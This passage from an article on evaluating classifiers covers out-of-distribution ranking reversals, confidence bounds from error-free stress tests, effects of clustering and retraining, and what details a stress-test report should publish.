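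An average can also hide reversals. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for large groups of items on which models with better ordinary accuracy tended to do worse. They used hundreds or thousands of models per data set, some for the search and others to check the result. On chest X-rays, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the full new test set, but −0.60 on a selected group of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the set. Such a group made up about half the items in a data set of toxic and harmless comments, but the largest in a set of drawings and photographs was only 6%.

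The average score can rise even if scores on most items fall. Suppose one model is more accurate than another on ordinary data, but scores 1 point lower on three quarters of the new items and 10 points higher on the rest. Its average on the new items is still 1.75 points higher.

Random groups of the same size kept the positive relationship, and groups of the hardest items showed almost none, so the search found something other than general difficulty. But checking the groups on new models doesn't show that the pattern would appear in new patients. Testing that would require new X-rays. According to the preprint, the positive relationship is "often" a result of combining different items, but in the published abstract Salaudeen and colleagues say only that it "can be". The weaker wording fits the large differences between data sets.

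*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the stable rankings come from the choice of benchmarks, because many popular ones don't change the spurious cues in a way that would hurt models relying on them. Stress sets often change exactly those cues. A good ordinary score is therefore weak evidence that a predictor will rank well on a stress set, and a good stress-set score is no stronger evidence that it will rank well on ordinary data.

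### Why the predictor fails

A reversed ranking doesn't identify the cause of the errors either. The models may rely on a spurious cue, but *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also lead models with higher ordinary accuracy to do worse on new data. A tester who suspects a spurious cue could clean the training labels and retrain the models. If the reversal then disappears, label noise probably contributed to it.

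A stress-set error rate alone does not show what caused the errors. To find the cause, the tester needs matched prompts, or an experiment that changes only the training data or only the predictor's design.

### A clean pass

A predictor that makes no errors on a stress set may still have a failure rate above zero. If that rate is p, the chance that the predictor passes all 300 of 300 independent prompts is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 passes give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the failure rate. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 independent prompts without an error.

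The bound applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the 300. If they came from ten templates and all the prompts in a template passed or failed together, the test would amount to ten independent trials, and the bound would be 26%. The bound also does not cover kinds of request that the author left out. If developers retrain the predictor on its failures and retest it on the same 300 prompts until it passes, the calculation no longer applies, because those prompts have become part of the training.

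Even a valid bound of 1% on the error rate may be too high. At that rate, a service that handles 100,000 requests a day could make 1,000 errors daily. People who want the predictor to fail can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of causing an error, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Real attackers learn from their attempts, so they will probably succeed more often.

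Whether the predictor is safe to use also depends on what happens after an error. A missed high-stakes request does less harm if a person reviews the answer anyway, and false alarms can do harm if they are so frequent that reviewers stop reading them. A stress test of the predictor alone measures neither effect. Xu and colleagues similarly say that their procedure supports decisions about the tested tasks and the permitted changes in their mix, but does not certify security in deployment.

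### What a report should state

Other people can judge a stress-test claim only if they know how the tester obtained it. The most useful details are the following.

- **The predictor:** its exact version and score threshold, and how many training runs the tester tried.
- **The prompts:** who or what wrote them, from which specification and templates, how many drafts the author discarded, and whether the author had seen any predictor's answers by then.
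- **The labels:** the written rule, who applied it, how often they agreed, and whether the training items followed the same rule.
- **The results by kind:** the number of prompts, misses and false alarms for each kind of request, on both the stress set and the ordinary test set.
- **The uncertainty:** the number of independent clusters as well as the number of prompts, with an interval that allows for them.
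- **The search:** how many groups, thresholds and predictors the tester compared, which comparisons the tester had planned, and what happened to the claims that failed.
- **The projection:** the assumed mix of requests and where it came from, if the report gives an error rate for use.

Publishing the result for each prompt lets readers weight the kinds of prompt to match their own mix, correct a disputed label or compare another predictor on the same items. If the prompts must stay private, the tester can still publish each one's kind, template, label and result under an anonymous identifier.

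For the invented classifier, a careful statement might read: "The classifier misclassified 250 of 500 agent instructions from ten templates (50%, 95% interval 33–67%). The author finished the prompts before running the classifier, and five annotators labelled them using the same rule as for the training items. If such instructions make up 1% to 10% of requests in use, and the error rate for each kind of request stays the same as in testing, the overall error rate would be about 8% to 12%. The test does not show why the classifier misclassifies these instructions."
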